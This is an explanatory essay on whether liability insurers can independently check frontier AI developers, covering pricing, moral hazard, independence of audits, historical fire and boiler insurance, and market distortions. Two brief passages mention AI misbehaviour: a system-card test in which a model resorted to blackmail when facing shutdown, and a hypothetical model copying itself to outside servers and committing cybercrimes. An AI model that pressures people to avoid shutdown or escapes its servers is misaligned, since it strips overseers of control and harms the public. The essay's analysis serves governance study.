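# Insurers as an independent check on AI developers, and their reliance on what developers disclose

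## How liability insurance works and where AI developers meet it

With liability insurance, a business pays an insurer a fee, and the insurer covers the damages and legal costs the business owes when it harms people. Since the insurer's own money is at stake, it has a reason to care how its customers behave. It can demand safety standards as a condition of cover, charge careful customers less, inspect them, and refuse to pay when they break the terms. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) argues that insurers could use these tools as a check on the makers of advanced AI, much as they did with fire, electricity and cars. Trout works for a start-up that sells AI insurance, though the research came before the job.

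*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes an insurer that would put the leading AI companies' own money at risk and enforce standards on them. But Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota and Josephine Wolff of Tufts University doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in a way that makes anyone safer. Much of the dispute depends on ordinary features of insurance that have nothing to do with AI.

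### The parties and the policy

The customer is called the insured, or policyholder. Large businesses usually buy insurance through a broker. The *Glossary of Insurance Terms* from NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, explains that a broker works for the customer but takes a commission from the insurer that makes the sale. The insurer signs the contract and must pay covered claims. It often passes part of the risk to a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers. Under an excess-of-loss arrangement, the insurer pays claims up to an agreed amount and the reinsurer pays the rest. Under a quota share, the reinsurer takes a fixed percentage of both premiums and losses.

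AI insurance often involves one more party, the managing general agent, which designs and sells policies backed by other companies' money. Armilla AI, a specialist in this market, is one. Two syndicates at Lloyd's of London, Chaucer and Axis Capital, back its policies. So the firm that examines an AI system may not be the one that pays when the system fails.

Suppose an online pharmacy buys liability cover for an AI system that answers customers' questions. The *premium* is the price of the cover, usually for a year. The *deductible* is the first part of any loss, which the pharmacy pays itself, say $100,000. The *limit* is the most the insurer will pay, say $5 million on top of the deductible. If the system tells customers the wrong doses and a court awards the victims $7 million, the pharmacy pays the first $100,000, the insurer pays the next $5 million, and the pharmacy pays the remaining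 $1.9 million.

A *condition* is something the insured must do to collect, such as having a pharmacist review every answer about dosage. An *exclusion* removes a kind of loss from cover. An *endorsement* is an amendment that adds or removes cover and overrides the main text of the policy. Insurers have used endorsements to add cover for AI and, more often, to remove it.

An insurer can influence a customer's conduct through a policy's conditions and price. The policy's limit also matters, because it caps what the insurer can lose. An insurer with $5 million at stake has little reason to spend $1 million finding out how an AI system works.

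### What a premium pays for

An insurer has to set the price of a policy before it knows what the claims will cost, so it estimates. Werner and Modlin, in their textbook for actuaries (the specialists who calculate insurance prices), build the premium from four parts: expected losses, the expense of handling claims, the expense of selling and running the policies, and a profit. Expected loss per customer is the frequency of claims multiplied by their severity, meaning their average cost.

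An insurer's profit is partly a charge for risk. Premiums may not cover the claims, so the insurer must hold capital in reserve, and whoever supplies that capital expects a return. The more uncertain or volatile the losses, the more capital the insurer needs and the more it has to charge.

Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Premium Foundations* puts the pieces into one formula:

premium = (expected loss + fixed expenses) ÷ (1 − variable expense rate − profit rate)

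Expected loss here includes the expense of handling claims. Variable expenses, such as the broker's commission, and profit are in the denominator because both are shares of the premium.

In a hypothetical example, an insurer covers 1,000 businesses that use AI agents for customer service. It expects 20 claims a year at an average cost of $150,000, so the frequency is 2% and the expected loss is $3,000 per business. Fixed expenses add $400 per policy. Commissions are 15% of the premium, and the charge for profit and capital is 5%. The premium is therefore $3,400 ÷ 0.80, or $4,250.

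Now suppose the insurer has the same best guess but much less confidence in it, and needs 17% instead of 5% to justify the capital it must set aside. The premium becomes $3,400 ÷ 0.68, or $5,000. Expected harm is unchanged, so the customer pays the extra $750 only because the insurer is less certain. This is one reason a careful company might want to let an insurer inspect its work, if the inspection would resolve the insurer's doubts.

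Werner and Modlin add that premiums and costs should balance for each kind of customer as well as in total. An employer of steelworkers on high-rise buildings should pay more for injury insurance than an employer of clerks. Insurers can reward care with lower premiums only if they can see who is careful. If an insurer sets prices by company size and industry alone, a business that halves its risk still pays the same premium.

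### Own losses, harm to others, and the main lines of insurance

Liability insurance, also called third-party cover, pays what the insured owes to others, while first-party cover pays for the insured's own losses. A single policy can contain both. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes one that goes on sale on January 1, 2027, for American businesses that use AI agents. Its first-party cover may reimburse money that an agent sends to a fraudster, or usage charges from an agent stuck in a loop. Its third-party cover may pay legal costs and damages when somebody sues over discrimination, copyright infringement or injury.

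Third-party coverage matters more as a check on AI companies. A business already has good reason to avoid losing its own money, but it may neglect harm to strangers. Liability, backed by an insurer, is supposed to make the business bear the cost of that harm.

Most businesses that use AI hold a mix of older lines of insurance, each of which defines a loss differently, rather than a dedicated AI policy. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) compares how several of these lines respond when AI goes wrong, and *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) does the same for the cover that company leaders carry.

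| Line | What the insurer pays for | An AI loss that fits | A loss that may not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General liability | Bodily injury and property damage from the insured's products or operations | An AI-controlled machine injures a visitor | A client loses money on a wrong answer |
| Professional and technology errors ("errors and omissions") | Other people's losses from mistakes in the insured's services | A software firm's AI tool miscalculates a client's accounts | Invented facts or biased output, where the wording is vague |
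| Cyber | Data breaches, attacks and the disruption they cause | An attacker tricks an AI agent into leaking customer records | An AI error with no break-in |
| Directors' and officers' | Claims against a company's leaders over their decisions | Shareholders sue over poor oversight of an AI product | An injured customer's claim against the company itself |

These lines of insurance can leave an AI mistake uncovered. If an agent deletes a client's records, a cyber insurer may deny the claim because no hacker was involved, and a general liability insurer may deny it because nobody was hurt. However, EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) notes that many existing cyber and general liability policies already cover AI risks, whether or not their insurers intended it.

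### Moral hazard and adverse selection

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the harm. Even acting in good faith, a company that pays staff to check its chatbot's answers may decide, once it has insurance, that the checking is no longer worth the wages. Jia and colleagues warn that a business that relies on insurance may skimp on testing its AI for bias or checking its outputs. Deductibles and limits partly remedy this by leaving some of the loss with the insured.

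Adverse selection is a problem with who chooses to buy insurance. Suppose half the businesses in a market have expected losses of $1,000 a year and half have $5,000, and the insurer cannot tell which is which. It has to charge everyone at least $3,000 to break even. Many of the safer businesses decide this is a bad deal and leave, so the average expected loss among the remaining customers rises and the price climbs towards $5,000. The insurer may end up covering only the riskiest businesses, or leave the market. The economists George Akerlof, Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz worked out the theory in the 1970s.

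Jia and colleagues found a hint of adverse selection in a survey of 600 people who make insurance decisions for businesses in six countries. Businesses that used generative AI more, or had already suffered severe failures with it, showed more demand for insurance. I think this is weak evidence, because heavy users may simply have more to insure. Their greater demand is adverse selection only if the insurer cannot tell which businesses are riskier and charge them more.

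Both problems arise because the insured knows more than the insurer about its risks before it signs and about its conduct afterwards. Insurers need information to solve them, but they have little about AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's market. The survey found that underwriters, who decide whether to cover a risk and at what price, collected little data on how their customers used AI and often could not tell whether those customers used it at all.

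### Deployers and developers

The insured in the examples so far has been a pharmacy or a software firm. Both are deployers, which are businesses that use someone else's AI model in their own products or work. A developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains the model. Many sellers of AI applications count as deployers because they build on a model they did not make.

Zhu expects lawsuits against developers to allege a defective design or a model that does not perform as promised, and lawsuits against deployers to allege that they misused the system or failed to supervise it. When 16-year-old Adam Raine died by suicide in 2025 after long exchanges with ChatGPT, his parents sued OpenAI over the product's design. A bank whose AI system unfairly rejected loan applicants would more likely have to defend its decision to rely on the system.

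Contracts shift much of the cost to deployers. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms cap what it owes a business customer at the fees that customer paid over the previous twelve months, and other developers offer similar terms. The main exception is intellectual property claims, which several developers promise to cover for their customers. A cap binds only the customer who agreed to it, so it does not stop an injured third party from suing the developer.

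Most of the AI insurance on sale in 2026 is for deployers and sellers of applications. Cowbell's policy is for businesses that use agents. Testudo, a start-up, targets medium and large companies that deploy generative AI, and the insurer HSB targets small businesses that use AI tools. Munich Re, by contrast, covers both providers and users of AI if a model fails to reach an agreed level of accuracy, and AXA XL sells an endorsement only to companies that develop or deploy their own generative models. CSIS argues that a company that controls its model is easier to underwrite than one that merely uses it, because only the former can answer the insurer's questions about training data and testing.

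The largest developers differ from other insurance customers mainly because of their size. The specialist AI policies that CSIS surveyed stop at $25 million to $50 million per insured. OpenAI has reportedly arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon, but that is at most a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in 2025 to settle a copyright case. Anthropic's insurance did not cover the whole settlement, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). In that filing, made before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic also warned that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, and disclosed rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance. Some developers have considered insuring themselves instead.

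All this limits what an insurer can change. A deployer's insurer can ask for human approval of large payments, a spending cap, good records, and tight limits on what an agent may touch. These precautions are useful, but the deployer cannot retrain the model. An insurer could in principle put some indirect pressure on developers by charging less to deployers that choose a safer model, but it would first have to know which model was safer. Deployers also have only a handful of leading developers to choose from, and CSIS finds that even large deployers accept terms from these developers that they would refuse from other suppliers.

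The developer controls the safeguards inside and around the model. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, tests what the model can do and how it behaves, filters its inputs and outputs, watches for misuse, and decides who gets access. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic restricted Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, to a programme of vetted users.

Developers publish a fair amount about this work, mostly in system cards, which accompany new models and describe the tests and their results. Some of these results are unflattering. For example, Anthropic disclosed in its Claude 4 system card that the model had resorted to blackmail in a test scenario where it faced being shut down. California now also requires major AI companies to report their safeguards to the government.

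An underwriter can learn from a system card what kinds of failure to worry about. But as Zhu points out, test results of this kind are not loss experience, because they do not show how often a failure will lead to a claim or how much the claim will cost. An insurer needs both numbers to calculate a premium. The developer also writes the card itself, so an insurer that uses it to price the developer's risk is relying on the applicant's own account.

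## What makes an insurer's check independent of the developer

An insurer that works from the developer's own report will tend to miss whatever the developer missed. A constructed example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a developer's check misses a serious flaw 10% of the time, and an insurer adds a second check with the same miss rate. If the two checks are independent, only 1% of flaws get past both. But if the insurer relies on the developer's report, and so repeats the developer's misses 80% of the time, the share that gets past both is:

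0.1 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.082, or 8.2%

Out of 1,000 serious flaws, the developer misses 100. The independent insurer catches 90 of these, while the insurer that relies on the developer's report catches 18. Better experts would raise that 18 to 20 at most, because they would still be copying the developer's answer on the other 80. An independent insurer that missed half of all flaws would still catch 50.

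The percentages are invented, and real checks can miss the same problems even when they don't rely on the same report, for instance if both teams run the same public test.

### Who owns a safeguard

Software engineers have long had to decide what makes a check independent. The National Academies define independence as a checking team's freedom "to operate without interference or restraint". NASA's *IV&V Overview* (independent verification and validation) follows a stricter definition from IEEE, an engineers' association. It requires the checkers to use their own expertise, a separate organisation to decide what to test and how, and a budget that the developer does not control.

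An insurer does not have a fully independent budget, since the developer pays it premiums. But the criteria for independence only help checkers reach an honest conclusion. They do not oblige the developer to act on it, and an insurer could help with that.

A safeguard is any measure to prevent or limit harm from an AI system. An outsider *owns* a safeguard if it sets the requirement, verifies that the developer meets it, and can penalize the developer for failing. The developer must also be unable to switch off any of this alone. Suppose a developer promises to test each new model for hacking ability before release. The developer owns this safeguard if it chooses the pass mark, runs the test and can drop the promise when a rival gets ahead. If an insurer instead writes the pass mark into the policy, tests the model itself and can end the cover, the insurer owns the safeguard, at least until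 the policy expires.

To own a safeguard in this sense, an outsider needs a *stake in the outcome*, because without one it has little reason to set a demanding requirement. It also needs *its own information* to verify compliance, *power over the developer* to penalize noncompliance, and the *skill to judge* what it finds.

An insurer loses money only on covered claims, up to the policy limit, so its financial stake is narrower than the harm an AI system might do. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, warns that a liability insurer can also cut its losses through legal manoeuvring. For example, a company that destroys records of its own negligence reduces its liability without preventing accidents.

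An insurer's power over a developer depends on whether the developer can do without it. CSIS gives an extreme example from shipping. Nearly all major oil terminals turn away tankers that lack liability cover, so when sanctions stopped insurers from covering tankers carrying Iranian oil in 2012, Iran's exports plummeted. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue that small AI vendors are in a similar position, because business customers want them insured. (All three have worked for AIUC, a start-up that develops AI standards and audits for insurers.) Microsoft, by contrast, promised in 2023 to cover copyright claims against its customers itself.

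A large developer can set up a captive, an insurance company that it owns. Trout considers captives too dependent on their owners to be a real check on the industry. A mutual, which its policyholders own together, is more likely to be a real check because no single company controls its board.

### Which tools act before harm

Baker and Swedloff (2012), in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, sort liability insurers' tools into seven categories and argue that these tools can work as a form of regulation. Six specific tools matter most for AI developers, and insurers can use all of them before a loss except refusal to pay.

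Conditions of cover come closest to a check that the insurer owns, because the insurer sets the requirement before it takes on the risk. But a condition does little unless someone verifies that it is met. Edward Atkinson, who ran a Boston fire insurer in the late nineteenth century, inspected large buildings that his company did not cover and found "worthless hose hung up to satisfy the 'insurance man'". CSIS reports that underwriters at the insurer Beazley now ask applicants structured questions about AI governance before they offer cover, but the applicants supply the answers.

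Risk-based premiums also work before harm occurs, but only if the customer knows which precautions will lower the price. Insurers need more skill to set them than to use any other tool, because they have to estimate how much each precaution reduces expected losses. A cruder premium based on the size of a developer's business can at best discourage growth.

Inspection gives the insurer its own information. Inspection alone can't make a developer act on the findings, so insurers combine it with policy conditions or premiums. Findings also go out of date, and AI systems change much faster than buildings. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

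Mid-term monitoring lets an insurer keep checking a developer after the policy starts. Trout cites a study of American drivers who let their insurers monitor them in exchange for possible discounts. They were safer than average to begin with and became 30% safer still. The result is encouraging, but the drivers volunteered, and a developer might not. An insurer can monitor some things without permission. For example, Brundage and colleagues describe a project that checks AI services for changes in a model's "fingerprint". An insurer could use it to detect that a developer has altered a model, but not to determine whether the change was dangerous.

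An insurer can refuse to renew a developer's policy before another loss occurs, though it often does so in response to an earlier one. How much pressure this puts on the developer depends on whether other insurers will cover it. The developer may also release several models before a one-year policy expires.

An insurer can refuse to pay only after harm has occurred. The prospect of refusal may make a developer more careful, but the insurer learns whether the developer kept its promises when it investigates the claim, which is too late for the victims. If the developer cannot compensate them itself, the refusal also leaves them worse off. An insurer that expects to refuse the worst claims easily also has less at stake, and so less reason to inspect the developer beforehand.

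### Auditors, evaluators and regulators

An insurer is one of several possible outside checks on a developer. The developer can also hire an auditor to verify its claims or let a specialist organisation such as METR or Apollo Research evaluate its models, and a government can regulate it.

| Outsider | Stake in the outcome | Own information | Power over the developer | Skill to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
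| Insurer | Pays covered claims, up to the limit | Whatever the policy lets it inspect | Price, conditions and withdrawal, if the developer needs cover | Strong on claims, weak so far on AI |
| Paid auditor | Its reputation and future fees | Private records that the developer opens | Can withhold approval | Depends on the firm |
| Outside evaluator | Its reputation and future access | Its own tests, on models the developer provides | Can publish, if the contract allows | Strong on AI, but few staff |
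| Regulator | Public and political pressure | Whatever the law lets it demand | Legal orders and penalties | Depends on funding |

Auditors have a conflict of interest when the companies they audit choose and pay them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, measured the effect in a two-year experiment on industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the existing system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal standard, although the true figures were typically higher. According to a later report on the experiment, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2019), the researchers assigned auditors to some plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution. Because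 the researchers changed both who chose the auditor and who paid, the result does not show which mattered more.

Developers choose and pay their insurers, but an insurer that understates a customer's risk loses money if the premium is too low to cover the claims. When losses are rare, this penalty can come late. An insurer could underprice AI risk for years to win customers before a large claim exposed the mistake.

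Having insurers pay the auditors could combine the strengths of both. Brundage and colleagues call insurers "natural principals for auditing services" because insurers profit from an accurate picture of the risk. They stop short of recommending this arrangement because there is little evidence on how well it works. Two of the paper's many authors, Trout and Dattani, also work for AIUC.

But hiring an auditor does not guarantee independent information. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They can rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and the top two levels were not yet feasible in January 2026. An insurer that buys a low-level audit may still be close to the 8.2% case.

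Outside evaluators have more of the necessary skill, but they depend on developers for access. Developers take part voluntarily and negotiate the terms, so an evaluator may hesitate to publish something that could make it lose access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist non-profits and government-backed institutes together have only a few hundred full-time staff who work on the safety of leading AI systems. METR has between 21 and 50 people, and Apollo Research has 15 to 20.

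A regulator has the most power, because a developer cannot switch regulators as easily as it can switch insurers. In an article that the Cato Institute published in condensed form, the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue object that regulators generally have no advantage in information and do not earn more for good performance. The first objection also applies to AI insurers. CSIS objects that insurers do not answer to voters and have no duty to consider the public interest beyond their own losses.

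### Fire, boilers and electrical goods

Insurers have sometimes passed all four tests by employing their own engineers. In 1835 Zachariah Allen and other Rhode Island mill owners founded a mutual fire insurer that accepted only well-protected factories. According to *Zachariah Allen (1795-1882)*, the group of mutuals that grew out of it inspected its members' factories periodically.

Atkinson (1900), in *The Prevention of Loss by Fire*, describes how much effort it took for an insurer to inspect mills and enforce fire safety. When he became president of the Boston Manufacturers Mutual in 1878, company officers inspected mills haphazardly, about once a year. He cancelled policies on mills that could not meet the standard and organised quarterly inspections, with several mutuals sharing the cost. He also insisted on automatic sprinklers as a condition of cover, although some of his colleagues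 doubted that they worked. Installing them everywhere took about twenty years.

The mutuals' records showed that broken lanterns had caused many fires. Inspectors found no safe lanterns in the mills, so Atkinson's company spent five years developing one with a manufacturer. After half of a mill's roof burned, somebody looked behind the panelling in the other half and found rats' nests made of oily waste, which can catch fire on its own. The mutuals had the panelling removed from other mills.

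Owners did not always meet the insurers' conditions before a fire. The mutuals suffered their largest single loss at mills with sprinklers in only some of the rooms. Atkinson's company had renewed the policies on condition that the owners extend the system, and the fire came six weeks before the work was due to finish. The company had already reduced its share of the risk, so it lost less than usual. FM, the mutuals' successor, still sends engineers to its customers' sites, and *Our organization* puts their number at nearly 2,000.

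In the 1850s, a steam boiler exploded in the United States almost once every four days, according to Munich Re's *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler*. The founders of the company now known as HSB started it in 1866. They reasoned that insurance would give owners an incentive to have their boilers inspected and would also guarantee the quality of the inspection, Munich Re explains. In 1869 the company had 2,500 boilers under its care, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*, which quotes a company report from that year. The company accepted no boiler until it was in good repair.

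By about 1916, boiler insurers were spending roughly half of their premium income on inspection. Fitch, in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, lists 178,992 defects that inspectors found in 1915. About one in eight was dangerous, and 40 boilers had no pressure gauge. Fitch reports that inspection lowered the share of premiums that insurers paid out in claims. He was speaking for his own trade, but insurers would hardly have kept spending this much on inspection if they thought it was useless. He also reports that most railway locomotives had no boiler insurance and a terrible record of explosions, which began to improve after a federal commission took control of their design and inspection.

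After a series of fires at the 1893 world's fair in Chicago, fire insurers also hired an electrical inspector, William Henry Merrill, and funded the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. Wernick's *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc* recounts the laboratory's first test, on an asbestos paper that the manufacturer claimed would neither absorb water nor burn. Merrill could not make it burn, but he found that it did absorb water.

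In a 1914 speech that Schulte (2012) reprints in *Fire Protection History-Part 91*, Merrill argued that testing a sample reveals too little about the goods that later leave the factory. His inspectors therefore visited about 1,000 factories and put the laboratory's label only on products that matched the approved sample. Similarly, a safety evaluation reveals too little about an AI model that changes afterward.

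Around 1916, manufacturers' testing fees replaced the insurers' direct funding of the laboratory, which brought back the conflict of interest that auditors face. The laboratory could still refuse to list a product as safe. Electric irons went on sale in 1912 and often started fires, and it did not list one until 1926. Car insurers later funded a similar effort to crash-test cars.

Insurers of mills and boilers had advantages that an AI insurer lacks. Many of the hazards were visible, so an inspector could find a cracked boiler plate or a bad lantern without relying on the owner's records. Losses were frequent enough to show which precautions worked. The technology also changed slowly enough that a safety measure could take twenty years to spread and still be useful.

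Some AI products come closer to these conditions than others. CSIS notes that Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. The tool does one job, and an insurer can count its mistakes. A general-purpose model can do far more, and its rarest failures may be the most expensive. Trout says that outsiders can attack a live AI system to look for weaknesses, which is much cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear plant. But they can attack only systems they can access, and Brundage and colleagues find that outside assessors typically cannot see the AI systems a developer uses internally.

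## When insurance makes a company more careful and when less

Insurance can make an AI developer less careful, even when the insurer has full access to the developer. An insured developer has less reason to prevent harm, a problem known as moral hazard, and the insurer's prices and inspections have to make up for that before they reduce harm overall. Trout calls the balance the *net regulatory effect*, which is the harm the insurer's efforts prevent minus the harm moral hazard adds. If it is negative, the public would be safer without the policy.

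### One precaution, five firms

Suppose a firm's AI system has a 5% chance each year of causing $100 million of harm to strangers. For $2 million a year, the firm could pay staff to monitor the system around the clock, which would cut the chance to 2%. Expected harm would fall from $5 million a year to $2 million. The monitoring is worth buying, since it prevents $3 million of expected harm a year for $2 million.

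Whether the firm buys it depends on who pays for the harm. Suppose the firm is liable for all the harm and cares only about its average yearly costs. Suppose also that insurers charge the expected loss, with nothing added for expenses or profit.

| Firm | What the precaution saves the firm each year | Does it spend the $2 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Solvent and uninsured | $3 million in expected damages | Yes |
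| Fully insured at a flat premium | Nothing | No |
| Fully insured, with a premium that falls from $5 million to $2 million | $3 million in premiums | Yes |
| Uninsured, with only $40 million in assets | $1.2 million in expected damages | No |
| Same $40 million in assets, but obliged to carry full cover at a risk-based premium | $3 million in premiums | Yes |

The uninsured firm with $40 million is *judgment-proof*, meaning it cannot pay all the damages it might owe. It can lose only what it has, so it treats a $100 million loss as a $40 million one. The precaution would cut its expected damages from $2 million to $0.8 million. This $1.2 million saving is less than the precaution's $2 million cost, so the firm does not take it. Any firm with less than about $67 million would make the same choice, because its expected saving, 3% of its assets, would be less than $2 million.

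Such a firm also has no reason to buy insurance unless someone requires it to. Without insurance, it expects to pay $2 million a year in damages. With full cover, it would pay $2 million for the precaution and $2 million for the premium, or $4 million a year in total.

Insurance can reduce the expected harm from the judgment-proof firm, but not from the solvent one, which was already buying the precaution. A flat premium makes the solvent firm stop buying it, which raises expected harm from $2 million to $5 million, and a risk-based premium only brings the harm back to $2 million. For the judgment-proof firm, compulsory cover at a risk-based price reduces expected harm by $3 million compared with no insurance.

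The premium has to track the risk closely, though not perfectly. The insured firm buys the precaution only if its premium falls by more than $2 million, so the insurer has to notice and reward more than two-thirds of the improvement. If it rewards only half, the solvent firm is less careful than it would be without insurance.

A low coverage limit reduces the problem. With a flat premium and a limit of $25 million, the solvent firm would still have to cover $75 million itself. The precaution would save it $2.25 million, so it would still pay for the precaution, but it would not do so if the limit were $50 million.

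### The dispute over insurers as regulators

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the article that the Cato Institute condensed, that insurers can reduce moral hazard and sometimes regulate safety better than governments do. Tom Baker and Rick Swedloff are more cautious in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, where they find that insurers' efforts vary widely between fields. In 2022 Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz challenged the whole idea, arguing that most of what insurers do only limits the extra harm that insurance itself would cause, as with the solvent firm above.

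They make the same point about deductibles, which encourage care only by leaving part of the loss uninsured, so that care can hardly be credited to insurance. Trout replies that even a small deductible can change behaviour a lot. That may be true, but it doesn't show that insured customers are more careful than they would be without insurance.

An insurer will do more than limit damage only if it wants its customers to cause less harm. It does once it has sold a policy, because every claim it prevents saves it money. Ben-Shahar and Logue add that an insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, cut its prices and win customers. In the long run the motive is weaker, because premiums fall along with risk, and a world without accidents would need no insurers. Ronen Avraham and Ariel Porat even argue, in *The Dark Side of Insurance* (2023), that insurers have an incentive to work together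 to increase harm. But car insurers lobbied to make airbags compulsory, which is evidence against this claim.

The insurer must also know which precautions work. Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that a company knows what precautions it has taken but often cannot tell how much each one reduces its risk, while an insurer can learn this from the claims of all its customers. Their argument is convincing for house fires and car crashes but much less so for advanced AI, where insurers have few claims to learn from and developers employ many of the leading experts.

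For insurance to reduce harm, the insurer has to change what its customers do. Insurers have done this with Lojack, a transmitter that helps to recover stolen cars. Lojack deters thieves in general, so much of the benefit goes to other people's cars, and owners buy it less often than they should. An insurer covers many of those other cars, so it gains when more owners install the device. Ben-Shahar and Logue report that insurers often offer a 20% discount to owners who do. The discount does more than offset carelessness caused by insurance, because uninsured owners would also buy too few.

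Directors' and officers' insurance clearly fails to make companies more careful. Baker and Swedloff describe research by Baker and Sean Griffith, who found that these insurers gave public companies no discounts for specific precautions and did not make precautions a condition of cover. One insurance official remembered sending a customer detailed recommendations, which the customer sent back because it did not want the advice in its files. The researchers attribute this to executives buying the insurance with shareholders' money and not wanting an insurer to interfere. Executives at a large AI developer could easily feel the same way.

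To justify paying to make a customer safer, an insurer also has to keep enough of the benefit. Abraham and Schwarcz point out that a rival can offer the newly safer customer a lower premium and take the business. Trout accepts this and cites evidence that insurers with a monopoly invest more in preventing losses.

Finally, insurance makes a company more careful only if fewer claims mean less harm. Trout cites research by Shauhin Talesh on insurance against employees' lawsuits, which found that insurers mostly coached employers on how to avoid being sued and did less to promote a healthy workplace. Gun insurance fails at an earlier step because insurers exclude most of the liability that might give them a reason to care about gun violence, which Baker and Swedloff call "deregulation by exclusion".

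Neither side claims that insurance always has the same effect. In the pollution studies that Trout summarises, insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes seems to increase harm, and at best reduces it slightly. Insurance against large accidents, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, seems to reduce harm overall. The studies cover different countries and kinds of policy, so the size of the accidents may not explain all of the difference, but the pattern suggests that whether insurance reduces harm depends on the kind of risk.

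### Trout's two steps

In a December 2025 article, Trout tries to answer that question in two steps. The first is to look for *distortions*, reasons why companies take too little care even when the law makes them liable. If there are none, insurance has nothing to improve. The second is to ask whether insurers will do the work needed to correct the distortions.

The Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supported the research. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), did not fund it, according to the article. The article recommends that the law require leading developers to insure against catastrophes, which could benefit companies like AIUC. But it finds little need for intervention in the market for small AI accidents, where AI insurers currently sell most of their policies.

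Trout expects the market to deal with many small accidents. If a chatbot keeps inventing facts, customers notice and leave, so its developer already has a good reason to fix it. Customers put much less pressure on a developer to prevent rare accidents that harm other people. In one of Trout's examples, a model copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it. Customers can't punish the developer by leaving, because none of them has used the model yet.

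### Why developers may take too little care

Trout finds several distortions among leading developers and considers the race for market share one of the most serious. Preventing a rare catastrophe does little to win customers this year. Trout cites news reports of rushed safety tests, OpenAI's decision to disband its team on controlling superhuman AI, and a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. This evidence suggests that developers neglect safety, but it does not show that competition is the cause.

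Insurers can't fix this with prices alone. Suppose the $2 million precaution also delays a product, and the firm loses $5 million in profit to a rival. The precaution now costs the firm $7 million and still saves it only $3 million in premiums. Society loses much less than $7 million, because most of the customers buy from the rival instead. Trout concedes that fair premiums would leave racing firms with the same trade-off as before. The hope is that an insurer, which has no stake in which customer wins, would impose a minimum standard on all of them. But this works only if developers need the cover and cannot get it from a more lenient insurer.

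Safety research creates a different problem, because rivals can copy the results. Suppose a $6 million project would produce a safeguard as good as the monitoring team, and five developers could then use it for free. Each would save $3 million a year. A developer that looks only one year ahead would not pay for the project alone, although the five together would save $15 million. An insurer that covered all five could profit from funding it.

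An insurer that covered only one developer would have no more reason to pay for research than the developer does. This is Abraham and Schwarcz's objection again, and it means competing insurers could neglect research just as competing developers do. Trout therefore prefers a single specialised insurer for the industry, but admits that even this insurer would not fund entirely new ways of building AI that had no bearing on its customers' existing products.

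Developers also share a reputation. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the public and regulators turned against the whole American nuclear industry, including companies that had done nothing wrong. A careless AI developer could bring a similar backlash on its rivals and would bear only part of the harm itself. Trout adds that a well-meaning developer could cause the same damage by mistake. The more developers who can each decide alone to release a dangerous system, the more likely one of them will misjudge the danger.

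But Three Mile Island is an awkward example for supporters of insurance, because the plant's operators already had liability cover. Trout says that sceptics "have a point" here, though nobody knows how many accidents there would have been without the insurer. A more basic problem is that a liability insurer pays the victims of an accident but doesn't usually pay rival developers for the customers they lose. It therefore has no more reason than the careless developer to protect those rivals. An insurer owned by the whole industry would have a reason to, which is part of Trout's case for a mutual.

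Trout no longer thinks insolvency is the main distortion, though many people would expect it to be. The article tests this by assessing which developers could survive a bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, many start-ups could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic were uncertain cases. Those judgements rest on figures from 2025, when investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion. Anthropic has grown a great deal since, so a $20 billion bill is less likely to bankrupt it now.

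Insurance can do little to make the richest developers more careful. A company that can pay $20 billion is judgment-proof only for larger losses, and insurers can't cover those either. Small developers are more like the $40 million firm in the example, but even they may have more to lose than their current assets. Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, whose work Trout discusses, point out that a bankrupt firm's owners also lose its future profits. If the $40 million firm expected future profits worth another $60 million, it would buy the precaution without any insurance. But a start-up that is about to run out of money may cut spending on safety to survive the year, because it is more worried about closing than about a lawsuit.

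The last distortion is overconfidence. Start-up founders tend to be optimists, and Trout argues that the developer most eager to build powerful AI quickly is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. Suppose the solvent firm wrongly believes its chance of an accident is 2% and the precaution would reduce it to 1%. It expects to save only $1 million, so it does not buy the precaution. An insurer that knows the true risk would charge $5 million, and that price would correct the mistake. But the firm thinks the cover is worth only $2 million, so it refuses the policy unless it is required to insure.

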